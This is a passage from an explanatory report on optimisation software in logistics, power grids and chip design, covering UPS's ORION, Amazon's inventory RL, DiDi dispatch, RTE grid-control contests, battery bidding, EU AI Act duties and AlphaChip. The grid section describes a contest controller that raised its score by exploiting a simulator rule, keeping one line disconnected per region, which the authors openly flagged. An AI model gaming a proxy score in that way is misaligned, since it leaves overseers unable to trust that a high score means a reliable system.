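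More efficient cooling may not reduce electricity use at a site that is short of power, because the operator can use the power saved to run more chips. Phaidra proposes doing this in AI halls. At a site limited to 100 MW, lowering PUE from 1.12 to 1.09 raises the power available for computers from 89.3 to 91.7 MW.

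## Optimisers in delivery, warehousing and dispatch, 2012 to 2026

In logistics, many of the software's commands go to people, such as van drivers and warehouse workers, rather than to equipment like the pumps and valves that cooling software controls. These workers may know things that are missing from the software's data, and they bear burdens that its objective may leave out.

### A route for every UPS driver

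The delivery company UPS plans its American routes with On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION). UPS has about 55,000 drivers in the United States, who typically make 140 to 160 stops a day. ORION searches for the cheapest order of stops that reaches customers within their promised time windows. It uses a mixture of established methods, including simulated annealing, and does not learn from data.

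*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version failed. After following the optimiser's routes by car for several months, the team concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day, so packages were no longer on the van's shelves in roughly the order of delivery. Some businesses got their deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting from them. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place.

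UPS gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or stop. The company had few written rules about what made a route good, so the team took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and built versions of it by hand for many different days. This led them back to the "base route", the customary order in which drivers passed through the streets of an area. They added it to the objective, which in simplified form became:

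**minimise travel + waiting + Σ aᵢ · (time late at customer i) + Σ bᵢ · (places outside i's usual range)**

Here a and b are penalties. Suppose a customer has always been between third and tenth on the route, and the penalty is 50 cents a place. Moving that customer to thirteenth adds a $1.50 penalty, so ORION makes the move only if it saves more than $1.50 elsewhere. Planners can adjust the ranges, for example to keep drivers closer to the base route at Christmas, when the vans are full. The team also raised the cost of left turns and of zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

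Much of the saving comes from not visiting the same neighbourhood twice. In one published example, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's. The number of drivers using ORION grew from 21 in 2008 to 1,697 in 2012 and 55,000 in 2016. Preparing each route took six days on average, including map corrections, and 700 people worked on the roll-out full time.

ORION cost $295 million. UPS reported total savings of $320 million by the end of 2015 and expected to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year at full use. Over 250 working days, the expected annual savings come to about 7 miles and $22 to $29 per driver per day. A finance group at UPS with no stake in the project verified the estimates, but it was still part of the company.

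UPS measured each delivery centre before, during and after installation. Some of the gain came from planners, who used ORION's results to improve the base routes and divide packages better among the vans. Installers could leave a centre only once it had met its improvement target for at least two weeks, so a centre might have passed by luck. But Holland and colleagues report that centres kept improving in their second year and beyond, which luck would not explain.

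The team admits that some drivers can do better than ORION because it misses things a person would easily notice. Drivers took two simulated rides in their own vans before they were "required to follow" its routes. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, they saw only the sequence of deliveries, not the map available to planners, and the route stayed fixed once they had left. This was closer to direct control than to advice, although a person carried out the commands. Staff could press a key to send a puzzling route to ORION's developers, so an objection could improve later routes.

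### Replaying past demand at Amazon

A retailer that orders too little loses sales, and one that orders too much ties up money in stock. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network at Amazon to choose how many units of each product to order each week. The weekly reward was:

**r = p · min(D, I) − c · a**

The first term is revenue, the price p times the units sold, which cannot exceed the demand D or the stock I. The second is the unit cost c times the number of units ordered, a.

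Madeka and colleagues used the past as their simulator. They assumed that Amazon's orders do not affect how many people want a product, how long suppliers take or what price Amazon charges, since it often matches competitors' prices. If so, the recorded demand would have been the same whatever Amazon had ordered, and the rest is bookkeeping. In this invented example, the retailer starts with 100 units and orders arrive a week later:

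| Week | Recorded demand | Stock and sales, ordering 100 a week | Stock and sales, ordering 60 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 in stock, 80 sold | 100 in stock, 80 sold |
| 2 | 120 | 120 in stock, 120 sold | 80 in stock, 80 sold |
| 3 | 60 | 100 in stock, 60 sold | 60 in stock, 60 sold |

Researchers can score both policies, or a million others, on the same record of demand. The larger orders sell 40 more units and leave 40 unsold. At a price of $10 and a cost of $6 per unit, they earn $1,400 if the leftover stock is worthless, compared with $1,480 for the smaller orders. If the leftover stock is worth what it cost, the larger orders earn $1,640. Madeka and colleagues counted leftovers as worthless in their main comparison and found that using other values made no substantial difference.

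An order changes only the stock, so software can replay past records with different orders and calculate the resulting stock exactly. It can also calculate how a slightly larger order would have changed the total reward, and it trains the network directly on that information. Engineers cannot replay a cooling plant's records this way, because the recorded temperatures depended on the old controller's settings.

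One part of the record does depend on past orders, because sales understate demand when a product sells out. Madeka and colleagues estimated the unrecorded demand from visits to the product's web page. If one visit in 20 normally leads to a sale, and a product sells 50 units before running out and then gets 400 more visits, its estimated demand is 50 + 400/20 = 70.

They also proved a limit on how far replayed results can be from the truth. For N products, T weeks and M candidate policies, with probability at least 1 − δ:

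**error in average reward ≤ T · R · √(ln(2M/δ) / 2N)**

R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible weekly reward. Having a hundred times as many products makes the bound ten times tighter. The proof assumes that products are independent, but a recession changes demand for thousands of them at once. The main assumption can also fail, for instance if customers who find a product out of stock stop coming back.

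The team trained the network on two years of data from 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. They reported a 23% improvement over a standard rule that orders up to a target stock level. The results in their table work out to 21%, as the network earned 79.3% of what perfect foresight would have earned and the rule earned 65.5%. A simple adjustment to the rule raised its score to 74.3%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap.

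The live trial was stronger than most of the cooling trials. A plant can run only one controller at a time, but Amazon could randomly assign 10,000 products to the network or to its existing system and run both for 26 weeks. The network's products had 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, with no detectable change in revenue. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, reported that trial again alongside two later ones:

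| Change against existing system | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not significant | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not significant |
| Sales | Not significant | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In the first trial the network ordered far more, yet stock fell and sales did not rise, probably because many of the units never arrived. In the original simulator, suppliers always delivered the full amount, but real suppliers may send part of an order or spread it over several weeks. For the later trials, Andaz and colleagues added a model of deliveries, and the reward rose. Random assignment makes these results fairly convincing, though the two groups of products were not fully separate, because when one product sells out, some customers will buy a similar one from the other group.

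By October 2025 Alibaba was using a learned policy to order stock for every product on Tmall, its online marketplace, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. A neural network picks a target stock level, and the order is that target minus what is already in stock or on its way. Alibaba estimates that the full roll-out cut the time goods spend in stock by one to two days without increasing shortages, but it made the comparison with a simulation of its old system.

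### Forecasting robot traffic

In many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves of goods to workers who stand in one place. Hundreds of robots share a floor, so the shortest path for one can cause a queue for others. In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon's robotics division described a set of models for this problem, trained on the recorded positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of robots.

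The division compared four designs. One models each robot with its neighbours, and another relates each robot to the whole floor. A third treats the floor as an image with several layers, and the last treats it as a network of connected points and tracks how the robots move through it over time. The published tests measure how well the models predict what the fleet will do. A good forecast could help a planner route robots around a jam before it forms, but the tests do not measure whether this prevents jams. They also do not verify Amazon's 2025 announcement that DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

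### Matching drivers to passengers

The nearest free driver is not always the best one to send, because a long trip may leave that driver somewhere with few passengers. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses RL to take this into account. Every two seconds, a conventional matching algorithm finds the set of driver–passenger pairs with the highest total score. RL supplies one part of the score, V(s), which is the income a driver at location s can expect over the rest of the day. Leaving out some scaling and a penalty for long pickups, the score for a trip from s to s′ is:

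**q · [w · f + (1 − w) · (γV(s′) − V(s))]**

Here f is the fare, q is the probability that nobody cancels, w is a weight and γ slightly discounts future income. Suppose w is one half, nobody cancels and there is no discount. A driver in the city centre can expect to earn another $40, and one in a suburb another $20. A $15 trip from the centre to the suburb scores 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, while a $12 trip within the centre scores 6, so the algorithm favours the cheaper trip.

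The software updates these values from live trips and needs no training on old records, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022), DiDi's account of the system. A separate feedback loop limits cancellations.

DiDi tested the new dispatcher for two weeks in five cities, switching between it and the old one every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, with results ranging from a 2.0% gain in one large city to a 0.7% loss in a small one. If the new dispatcher leaves drivers in good places, the old one benefits for a while and the test understates the difference. Alternating days in a building has the same weakness. After the full launch, DiDi compared its results with those of other cities and estimated a gain of 5.3% in its main business measure, which it did not name. The comparison was not randomised, so that figure may include the effects of other changes.

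### What limits a mistake

Most routing and matching decisions affect one van or one trip. A bad one wastes some miles or a few minutes, and the software soon makes another. But because one program makes all of these decisions, the same mistake can occur everywhere. A fault that cost a dollar a day per UPS driver, which no individual driver would notice, would cost nearly $14 million a year.

Only a comparison across many decisions can reveal a fault like that. Amazon made one using control products, and DiDi made one using alternating periods. Each company could have stopped its trial and kept its old method. UPS made a weaker comparison, using measurements from before and after the change, but it moved from one centre to the next and so had many chances to stop.

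Only some of the constraints on these systems are hard rules. DiDi's matching algorithm cannot assign two passengers to one driver, and at Amazon ordinary software adjusts each order to the supplier's minimum and batch size. ORION, however, treats a late delivery as a penalty to weigh against others. Madeka and colleagues wrote down limits on warehouse space, arriving goods and spending, but left including them in training to future work. Warehouse robots need a strict rule against collisions, and traffic software can enforce one by reserving each square of floor for one robot at a time, so that a bad forecast causes a delay rather than a crash.

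DiDi's drivers and passengers can cancel a match, and its software accounts for that possibility when it scores the match. UPS, by contrast, required its drivers to follow the route its software generated.

### Costs outside the objective

In the dispatch example, the suburban passenger waits longer because the trip would take a driver away from better-paid work. The score only partly reflects that wait, through the pickup penalty and the chance of a cancellation. Engineers can add a missing factor once they identify it, as UPS did with left turns.

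Managers' use of the savings is harder to account for. If ORION shortens a route by 20 minutes, UPS can let the driver finish earlier or put more packages in the van. Planners, not ORION, decide how much each van carries. Holland and colleagues report that ORION's better time estimates helped planners assign packages to vans, which produced further savings. They also say some drivers felt safer because they could concentrate on driving, but give no injury figures.

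Warehouse injuries have received much more scrutiny. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on Amazon. It said Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also said in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is larger because the industry average includes Amazon, which employs a large share of the industry's workers.

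The committee's staff also described an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria, which linked injuries to the pace of work. Early in the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining workers for being too slow, and the study's researchers found that this lowered the risk of injury. They recommended keeping the change, but according to the committee's staff, Amazon's leadership refused.

Amazon replied that the report was wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. It said that another internal team had reviewed Soteria and found the analysis invalid, and that the company's US injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019. That fall does not refute the committee's comparison, because a rate can drop and still be above average. The objection to Soteria matters more, because infection controls, staffing and the mix of goods also changed during the pandemic. Outsiders would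 need the underlying data to judge which team was right.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The warehouses with robots had fewer severe injuries but more minor ones. This could be because robots remove some of the walking and heavy work but leave people repeating the same movements faster.

On this evidence, the required pace, which managers set, is a more likely cause of the injuries than any particular optimiser. DeepFleet cannot have caused injuries that happened before Amazon introduced it, and none of these studies isolates the effect of inventory or routing software. A proper test would keep the robots and software the same and change the required pace at randomly chosen warehouses.

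Better optimisation could still contribute to injuries. If robots bring shelves to workers sooner and managers raise targets to match, workers lift and reach more each hour. Amazon could prevent this by capping the number of items a worker handles per hour. Software could check this action constraint as easily as it checks a minimum pump speed.

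## Optimisers on electricity grids, 2016 to 2026

An electricity grid can fail much faster than a server aisle that has lost some of its cooling, which takes minutes to overheat. The grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations must match customers' demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (cycles a second) in Europe. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

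### Surviving the next failure

Operators run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service. Suppose three identical lines carry a total of 240 MW between two areas, and each can safely carry 100 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, so none is overloaded, but if one fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. This breaks the N-1 rule, so the operator has to reduce the total to 200 MW, although the lines have a combined capacity of 300 MW.

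The general calculation for one line after another fails is:

**new flow = f + L · fₑ**

Here f is the line's present flow, fₑ is the flow on the line that fails, and L is the share of fₑ that shifts onto the remaining line. In the example, L is one half, so the new flow is 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 120 MW. In a real network, L is different for every pair of lines and changes whenever a switch opens or closes.

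An overloaded line heats up until a protective device disconnects it, which shifts its power to the remaining lines. In a simulator built by the French grid operator RTE, the 2026 settings disconnect a line after more than three five-minute steps above its limit, or immediately at more than twice its limit. Under those settings, the operator would have about fifteen minutes before both remaining lines disconnected. In a real cascade, later failures can follow within seconds.

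The N-1 rule is an unusual constraint because it limits flows that would occur only if something failed. Sensors cannot measure these hypothetical flows, so control rooms repeatedly simulate the loss of each important element. Software that minimises cost would tend to use the 100 MW of capacity that the rule keeps free, so the rule must be included in its constraints.

### From National Grid to wind farms

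DeepMind had publicly discussed using machine learning on energy systems for months before Demis Hassabis said in March 2017 that the company was in early talks with National Grid, which ran Britain's transmission system. He told the Financial Times it would be amazing to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimisation alone, according to Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). Current±'s *National Grid in talks to use AI* reported that DeepMind was particularly interested in predicting peaks in supply and demand to make better use of renewable power.

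It is hard to see how grid control could have achieved the hoped-for 10% saving. Britain loses roughly 8% of its electricity in the wires, mostly in local networks that National Grid did not run at the time. Better forecasts can save fuel because fewer power stations need to be on standby, but saving a tenth of the country's energy would also require customers to use less. The talks produced no agreement, and Forbes reported in March 2019 that they were over.

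By 2019, DeepMind had applied forecasting to wind farms that supply Google (DeepMind, 2019). A neural network trained on weather forecasts and turbine records predicted the farms' output 36 hours ahead. The software then recommended how much electricity to promise the grid for each hour of the following day. DeepMind reported that machine learning had raised the value of the wind energy by roughly 20%, compared with making no such promises.

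This gain was in the value of the power, since a forecast does not make the turbines produce more. Suppose a wind farm can sell power for $20 per MWh as it arrives or $25 if it promises the power a day ahead, but must pay $40 for each promised MWh it fails to deliver. It promises 80 MWh for one hour and is paid $2,000 for them. If it produces 100 MWh, it sells the other 20 MWh for $400 and earns $2,400, which is 20% more than the $2,000 it would have earned without the promise. If it produces 60 MWh, it earns $1,200 with or without the promise, and at 40 MWh the promise halves its income from $800 to $400.

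A better forecast lets the owner promise more with less risk. An owner with an ordinary weather forecast could also make some promises, so DeepMind's baseline of no promises was weak, and the 20% does not show how much the neural network added to older forecasting methods. VentureBeat's *Google's DeepMind is using machine learning to predict wind turbine energy production* noted that the announcement gave little information about accuracy. The energy company Engie later planned to use the system at 13 wind farms in Germany, according to *Wind in the Forecast*.

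### Rerouting power in a simulator

RTE invited outsiders to train software on simulated networks in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The software mainly worked by switching lines between the two busbars that a large substation can have, which are thick conductors that join its lines and generators. Switching a line changes the paths that power can take through the network, at almost no cost. A substation with ten connections has 512 possible arrangements if the two busbars are treated as interchangeable. The software could also change the output of power stations, which costs money.

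RTE's first contest, in 2019, used a network with only 20 lines and five generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The contest showed that software, especially with reinforcement learning, could control such a network in real time, but *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reported that an "important gap to optimality" remained.

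*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) described a harder contest held in 2020. Each program ran a grid in five-minute steps for a simulated week, and the run ended if any customer lost supply. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track tested the programs on unfamiliar mixtures of renewable and conventional power. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0 and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for lower running costs.

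A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. Nine of the 24 test weeks in the first track and seven in the second went unfinished, and no team earned the points for lower costs. Marot and colleagues described some of the winner's moves as seemingly superhuman, but the scoring scale does not include a human operator's score for comparison.

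The top ten teams in each track, including those that used RL, all simulated possible actions before choosing one. In the second track, the runner-up scored 49.32 with a simple program that tried actions from a fixed list of 200. Most of the top programs used learning, but the runner-up's score suggests that much of their success came from simulating a short list of good actions.

### A controller without a learned decision rule

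The 2026 contest, organised with the European research project AI4REALNET, used a network with 186 lines and 62 generators. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe a controller that completed 189 of 208 test weeks. It uses quick approximations to find promising changes to switches, generators and storage, then simulates each one for ten minutes with a more accurate model. Leaving out small charges for wasted renewable power and changes to generators, and an extra weight on long overloads, the cost of a simulated state is:

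**cost = 200 · Σ (overload)² − Σ (spare capacity)²**

The sums cover all the lines, and each quantity is a fraction of the line's limit. If three lines are each 90% loaded, the cost is −3 × 0.1² = −0.03. If they are loaded at 50%, 70% and 110%, the cost is 200 × 0.1² − 0.5² − 0.3² = 1.66. The controller is designed to favour the first state, despite its higher average load, because a single overload can start a cascade.

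Simulation also filtered out bad proposals from a standard optimiser that adjusts generators, storage and renewable output. Used alone with its published settings, the optimiser completed 70 of 764 practice weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by a program that did nothing. Including it in the full controller, which simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them, raised the number of completed weeks from 631 to 706.

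Krame Kadurha and colleagues added learned components to propose actions, rank them or choose them directly. None gave a detectable benefit, and the one that chose directly performed worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tested. The result also doesn't show that RL has fallen behind since Baidu's win, because the networks and opponents were different.

One of the controller's successful tactics would make little sense on a real grid. The contest divided the network into three regions, and its rules cancelled an attack on a region if one of that region's attackable lines was already disconnected. The team therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region. In the practice weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62, and the controller completed 706 weeks instead of 679. But with the tactic, it failed in 33 weeks that it had completed without it.

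The contest's score was a proxy for grid reliability, and the engineers raised it by exploiting a rule of the simulator. They explained the tactic openly and warned that a real attacker could choose another line and take advantage of the missing capacity. In the three-line example, leaving one line disconnected would halve the flow that the N-1 rule allows, from 200 to 100 MW.

### Between the contest and the control room

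The controller failed 19 times in 208 weeks, or about once every eleven weeks, which is far too often for a national grid. However, the contest is a stress test that schedules an attack in each region about every 32 hours, which makes failures more likely. Its results therefore cannot predict how often the controller would fail in normal use.

In other ways the contest is easier than running a real grid. In 2020 the programs could see the complete state of the network, whereas operators work with missing and faulty measurements. The programs also tested their actions on a model with nearly the same physics as the simulated grid, so they faced few of the errors a model of a real grid would have. They only had to keep the grid running until the end of the week, so a program could break the N-1 rule for hours without penalty, as long as no line failed whose loss the grid couldn't survive.

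*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes, citing work from 2022, that learned controllers still fail in a significant fraction of scenarios. *MARL2Grid-TR*, a newer benchmark developed with grid operators, is still a simulation, but it is more realistic because it divides control among several programs, much as authority is often split on real grids.

### Batteries that trade their own power

On working grids, optimisers mostly trade electricity or advise people. Market-facing software makes offers, and the grid operator's own system decides which to accept.

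| Use | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead promises for wind power | Advisory, market-facing | Google reported live results in 2019 |
| Battery bidding | Market-facing | Commercial use |
| Solar forecasts | Advisory | Projects with Britain's operator |
| Help with switching and grid studies | Advisory | Operator tools and research prototypes |
| Reducing a data centre's demand | Direct control of one customer's load | Live trial, December 2025 |

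Tesla's Autobidder software offers power to the market from the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a well-known battery in South Australia that Tesla built for the French energy company Neoen. The battery opened in 2017 with a capacity of 100 MW and grew to 150 MW in 2020. It earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and by standing ready to correct sudden changes in frequency. Bidding software works over minutes or hours, while a controller at the battery responds to frequency changes in fractions of a second.

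Suppose a battery operator buys 100 MWh at $40 per MWh and can sell 85 MWh after losses. Selling at noon for $120 would earn 85 × 120 − 100 × 40 = $6,200. Waiting until evening would earn $21,500 if the price reaches $300, but only $1,100 if it reaches $60. The software can offer the power at $150 at noon, which keeps the battery full unless the price rises above that. A good bid depends on the evening price forecast and how likely it is to be wrong.

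Revenue alone doesn't show how well the software bids, because prices vary widely from year to year. A fairer test would replay recorded prices with different bidding rules, much as Madeka and colleagues replayed Amazon's recorded demand. This works for a small battery that hardly affects the price, but less well for one the size of Hornsdale, because the recorded prices partly depend on what the battery did, especially in the small market for frequency services.

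Income is also an imperfect measure of usefulness to the grid, because an owner can be paid for standing ready without being able to respond. The Australian Energy Regulator took Hornsdale's operating company to court for offering frequency services in 2019 that the battery could not deliver as promised, and in 2022 the Federal Court fined the company A$900,000. The case was about the battery's ability to respond and is not evidence of deliberate deception by the bidding software. Maximising income does not by itself require a program to check that the battery can deliver what is offered, so someone else has to test this.

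### Advice for operators

Forecasting is one of the easier ways to bring machine learning into a control room, because operators already use forecasts. National Grid ESO, Britain's system operator, announced work with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit co-founded by a former DeepMind researcher, on "nowcasts" of solar power for the coming minutes and hours. In a separate project with the Alan Turing Institute, it reported a 33% improvement in solar forecasting. Better forecasts let operators keep less power in reserve for passing clouds, but the 33% is not a saving in money or fuel.

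Other software speeds up the calculations behind the N-1 rule. As wind and solar power grow, operators have more situations to check in the same time. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for learned models that calculate power flows faster than conventional simulators. A fast model could wrongly classify a dangerous situation as safe. Operators can reduce that risk by using the model to sort thousands of cases and then running the full simulation on any that come close to a limit.

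Software that advises on switching comes closer to the operator's main decisions. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to relieve overloads forecast for the next day, and its staff choose among the suggestions. Marot and colleagues also expected the programs in RTE's contests to become assistants rather than fully autonomous. AI4REALNET (2026) describes plans for an assistant that combines RL programs with an operator interface and an alarm. An alarm could reduce the kind of constant checking that wore out Google's operators in advisory mode, but only if the software can detect when it needs an operator's help.

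Researchers have also begun to apply language models to power grids. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results. The project's first step was to link language models to existing grid-simulation software and plan how to test the agents. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, present a related assistant for control rooms and have released its code and tests for use on other systems.

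Google's best-known grid project concerns planning. In April 2025 it announced that Tapestry, a project of its parent company Alphabet, would help PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, process applications to connect new power plants. Engineers review the studies for these applications long before a plant produces any power, so they have time to find mistakes.

### Cutting demand at a data centre

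The clearest recent case of direct control is on the customer's side of the meter. In December 2025 the software company Emerald AI managed the power use of 96 NVIDIA chips at a data centre near London, run by the cloud company Nebius. Over five days the site received more than 200 simulated grid requests. Adshead reported in Computer Weekly that the software cut demand by up to 40% while critical computing jobs ran as normal. In an announcement, National Grid described both fast emergency cuts and longer, precise reductions at times of peak demand.

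This live test used real computers and power meters, but the grid emergencies were simulated. It was also small. If an eight-chip server uses about 14 kW, the whole cluster uses about 170 kW, and a 40% cut lowers demand by 68 kW. A useful response for a national grid would need hundreds or thousands of such clusters, but if 1,000 identical clusters all returned to full power in the same second, demand would jump by 68 MW. Operators could prevent this by limiting how fast each site's demand may rise, an action constraint that local equipment can enforce.

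### Limits that a bidder cannot change

A battery's software can choose its price, but it has no say in how much power the lines may carry. In Australia, PJM and many other markets, the operator's dispatch program accepts offers by solving a problem of this kind:

**minimise Σ p · g, subject to Σ g = D and |f + L · fₑ| ≤ F**

Each g is the amount of power accepted from one seller, and p is that seller's price. The accepted amounts must add up to the demand D. The second condition, the N-1 rule, applies to every line with limit F and to each single failure e that the operator checks.

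Suppose the three lines from the earlier example already carry 180 MW, and a battery at the sending end offers another 60 MW at $30 per MWh. The dispatch program accepts only 20 MW, because the lines may carry no more than 200 MW. The other 40 MW comes from the receiving end, even if it costs $90 per MWh there. Lowering the battery's price would not get more of its power accepted. Most European markets ignore lines inside large zones when matching buyers and sellers, so grid operators correct for this afterwards by paying some power stations to produce more and others less.

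Market rules add non-physical limits, such as price caps and penalties for false offers. Some of these take effect only after a breach. Hornsdale's unreliable offers lasted for months in 2019, and the fine came about three years later.

Protection relays are the grid's last safeguard. A relay measures the current or frequency at its own location and can open a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, without instruction from a market or control room. It would therefore still work if an optimiser sent a harmful command. But a relay that disconnects a line can overload the next one, and some relays protect the grid by cutting off customers. In August 2019, two large generating sites in Britain lost output almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Disconnecting them prevented a wider collapse, but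 an optimiser that relied on the same protection to contain its errors would still cause blackouts.

A cooling plant can fall back on a controller that keeps the servers cool on its own. Grids have automatic controls for frequency and voltage, but decisions about switching and unusual failures still depend heavily on trained operators. NERC, which sets reliability rules for North American grids, requires people in key real-time positions to hold its certificate. An advisory program can work under those rules without replacing anyone, provided the operators stay practised enough to manage without it.

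### The EU's rules for safety components

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) argues that operators must be able to audit a program's recommendations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies* lists similar requirements for grid companies, including traceable results, role-based access and human oversight. It also treats oversight as a legal requirement, because grids are critical infrastructure under the EU's AI Act.

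The Act itself more narrowly classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating. A safety component directly protects the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can function without it. Developers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and design it so that people can oversee and stop it.

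These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Software that automatically switches lines to prevent overloads is probably a safety component, while a program that bids a battery's power for profit probably isn't, even though its mistakes could affect the grid. Forecasts and recommendations are harder to classify because an operator makes the final decision but may have only a few minutes to check the advice.

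## Chip floorplanning by reinforcement learning, 2020 to 2024

Chip designers can spend weeks checking a layout before a factory makes the chip, whereas a grid operator may have only minutes to check a program's advice. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) described a Google program that learns to arrange the large components of a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, presented an improved version. Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024.

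### Hundreds of macros and millions of cells

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and lay out each one separately. A block of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), can contain up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. A macro is a large pre-designed component, usually a memory array, and a standard cell is a tiny one, such as a logic gate. Floorplanning means deciding where the large components go within a fixed area, and its central step is placing the macros.

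If two connected macros sit in opposite corners, the wire between them uses more power and its signal may arrive too late. If too many wires cross the same small area, some will not fit. Standard cells are so small that a program can treat them as points and place them almost optimally with established mathematics. Macros are too large for this approach.

A chip's components can be arranged in too many ways to try them all. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculated that 1,000 groups of components can fill a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10^2,500 ways, while the game of Go has about 10^360 possible positions.

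It also takes a long time to find out how good one arrangement is. Commercial design software has to place the standard cells and route the wires before engineers know the timing, the power use and whether everything fits. This takes four to eight hours for one of Google's layouts, according to slides from ISPD, a chip-design conference, and Mirhoseini and colleagues said it could take up to 72. RL needs tens of thousands of examples, and even 10,000 five-hour evaluations, run one after another, would take nearly six years.

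### Placement before AlphaChip

Engineers placed the macros by hand, ran the commercial software, studied the results and tried again. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, this took months. Programs had been placing chip components since the 1960s. Early ones repeatedly cut the circuit and the canvas into smaller pieces. This was fast, but a bad early cut could ruin the final layout.

Simulated annealing became popular in the 1980s. In chip layout, it makes random changes such as swapping two macros, shifting one to a neighbouring square or flipping one. It can optimise any score a computer can calculate, but it is slow on large circuits.

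Analytical placers score the whole layout with a smooth formula and move all the components in the direction that improves the score. RePlAce, a leading academic program from 2019, treats each component as an electric charge proportional to its area. The charges push components apart, while the formula also favours short wires. RePlAce took less than an hour on one processor to lay out Google's blocks. Mirhoseini and colleagues argue that it is limited because some important quantities, such as congestion and late signals, do not fit into a smooth formula.

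The chip-design software company Cadence has offered a commercial tool since 2019 that places macros and standard cells together, according to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025).

### How AlphaChip builds a layout

To simplify the problem, AlphaChip first uses a standard program to group the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters, keeping closely connected cells together. It then divides the canvas into a grid, which averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns in Google's experiments.

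A graph neural network turns the circuit into numbers that the rest of the software can use. Each macro or cluster i starts with a list of numbers vᵢ that describes its type, size, position and connections. The network then repeats two steps:

**eᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ), then vᵢ = the average of eᵢⱼ over all neighbours j**

Here f is a small learned network, and wᵢⱼ is a weight for the connection between i and j. After one round, a macro's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after three rounds they reflect components three connections away. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaChip tends to put macros on the same data path close together.

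The software places macros on the canvas one at a time, largest first, because a big one might not fit later. For each macro, a policy network gives every grid square a probability. The software then rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or fill any part of the grid beyond 60%. Suppose the network gives three squares probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the 0.5 square is too full. The software removes it, rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, and picks one at random with those odds. The density limit is therefore an action constraint, like a minimum pump speed.

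Once all the macros are in place, the software uses simulated forces to move the clusters of cells. Connected items attract each other like springs, with a force equal to the connection's weight times the distance between them, and overlapping items repel each other. The result is a rough layout of the whole block that the software can score quickly.

Every move earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns minus the proxy cost of the finished layout. A second network, the value network, estimates the final reward from a partial layout, so the software can tell whether a result was better than expected. It then adjusts the policy network to maximise the average of:

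**min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)**

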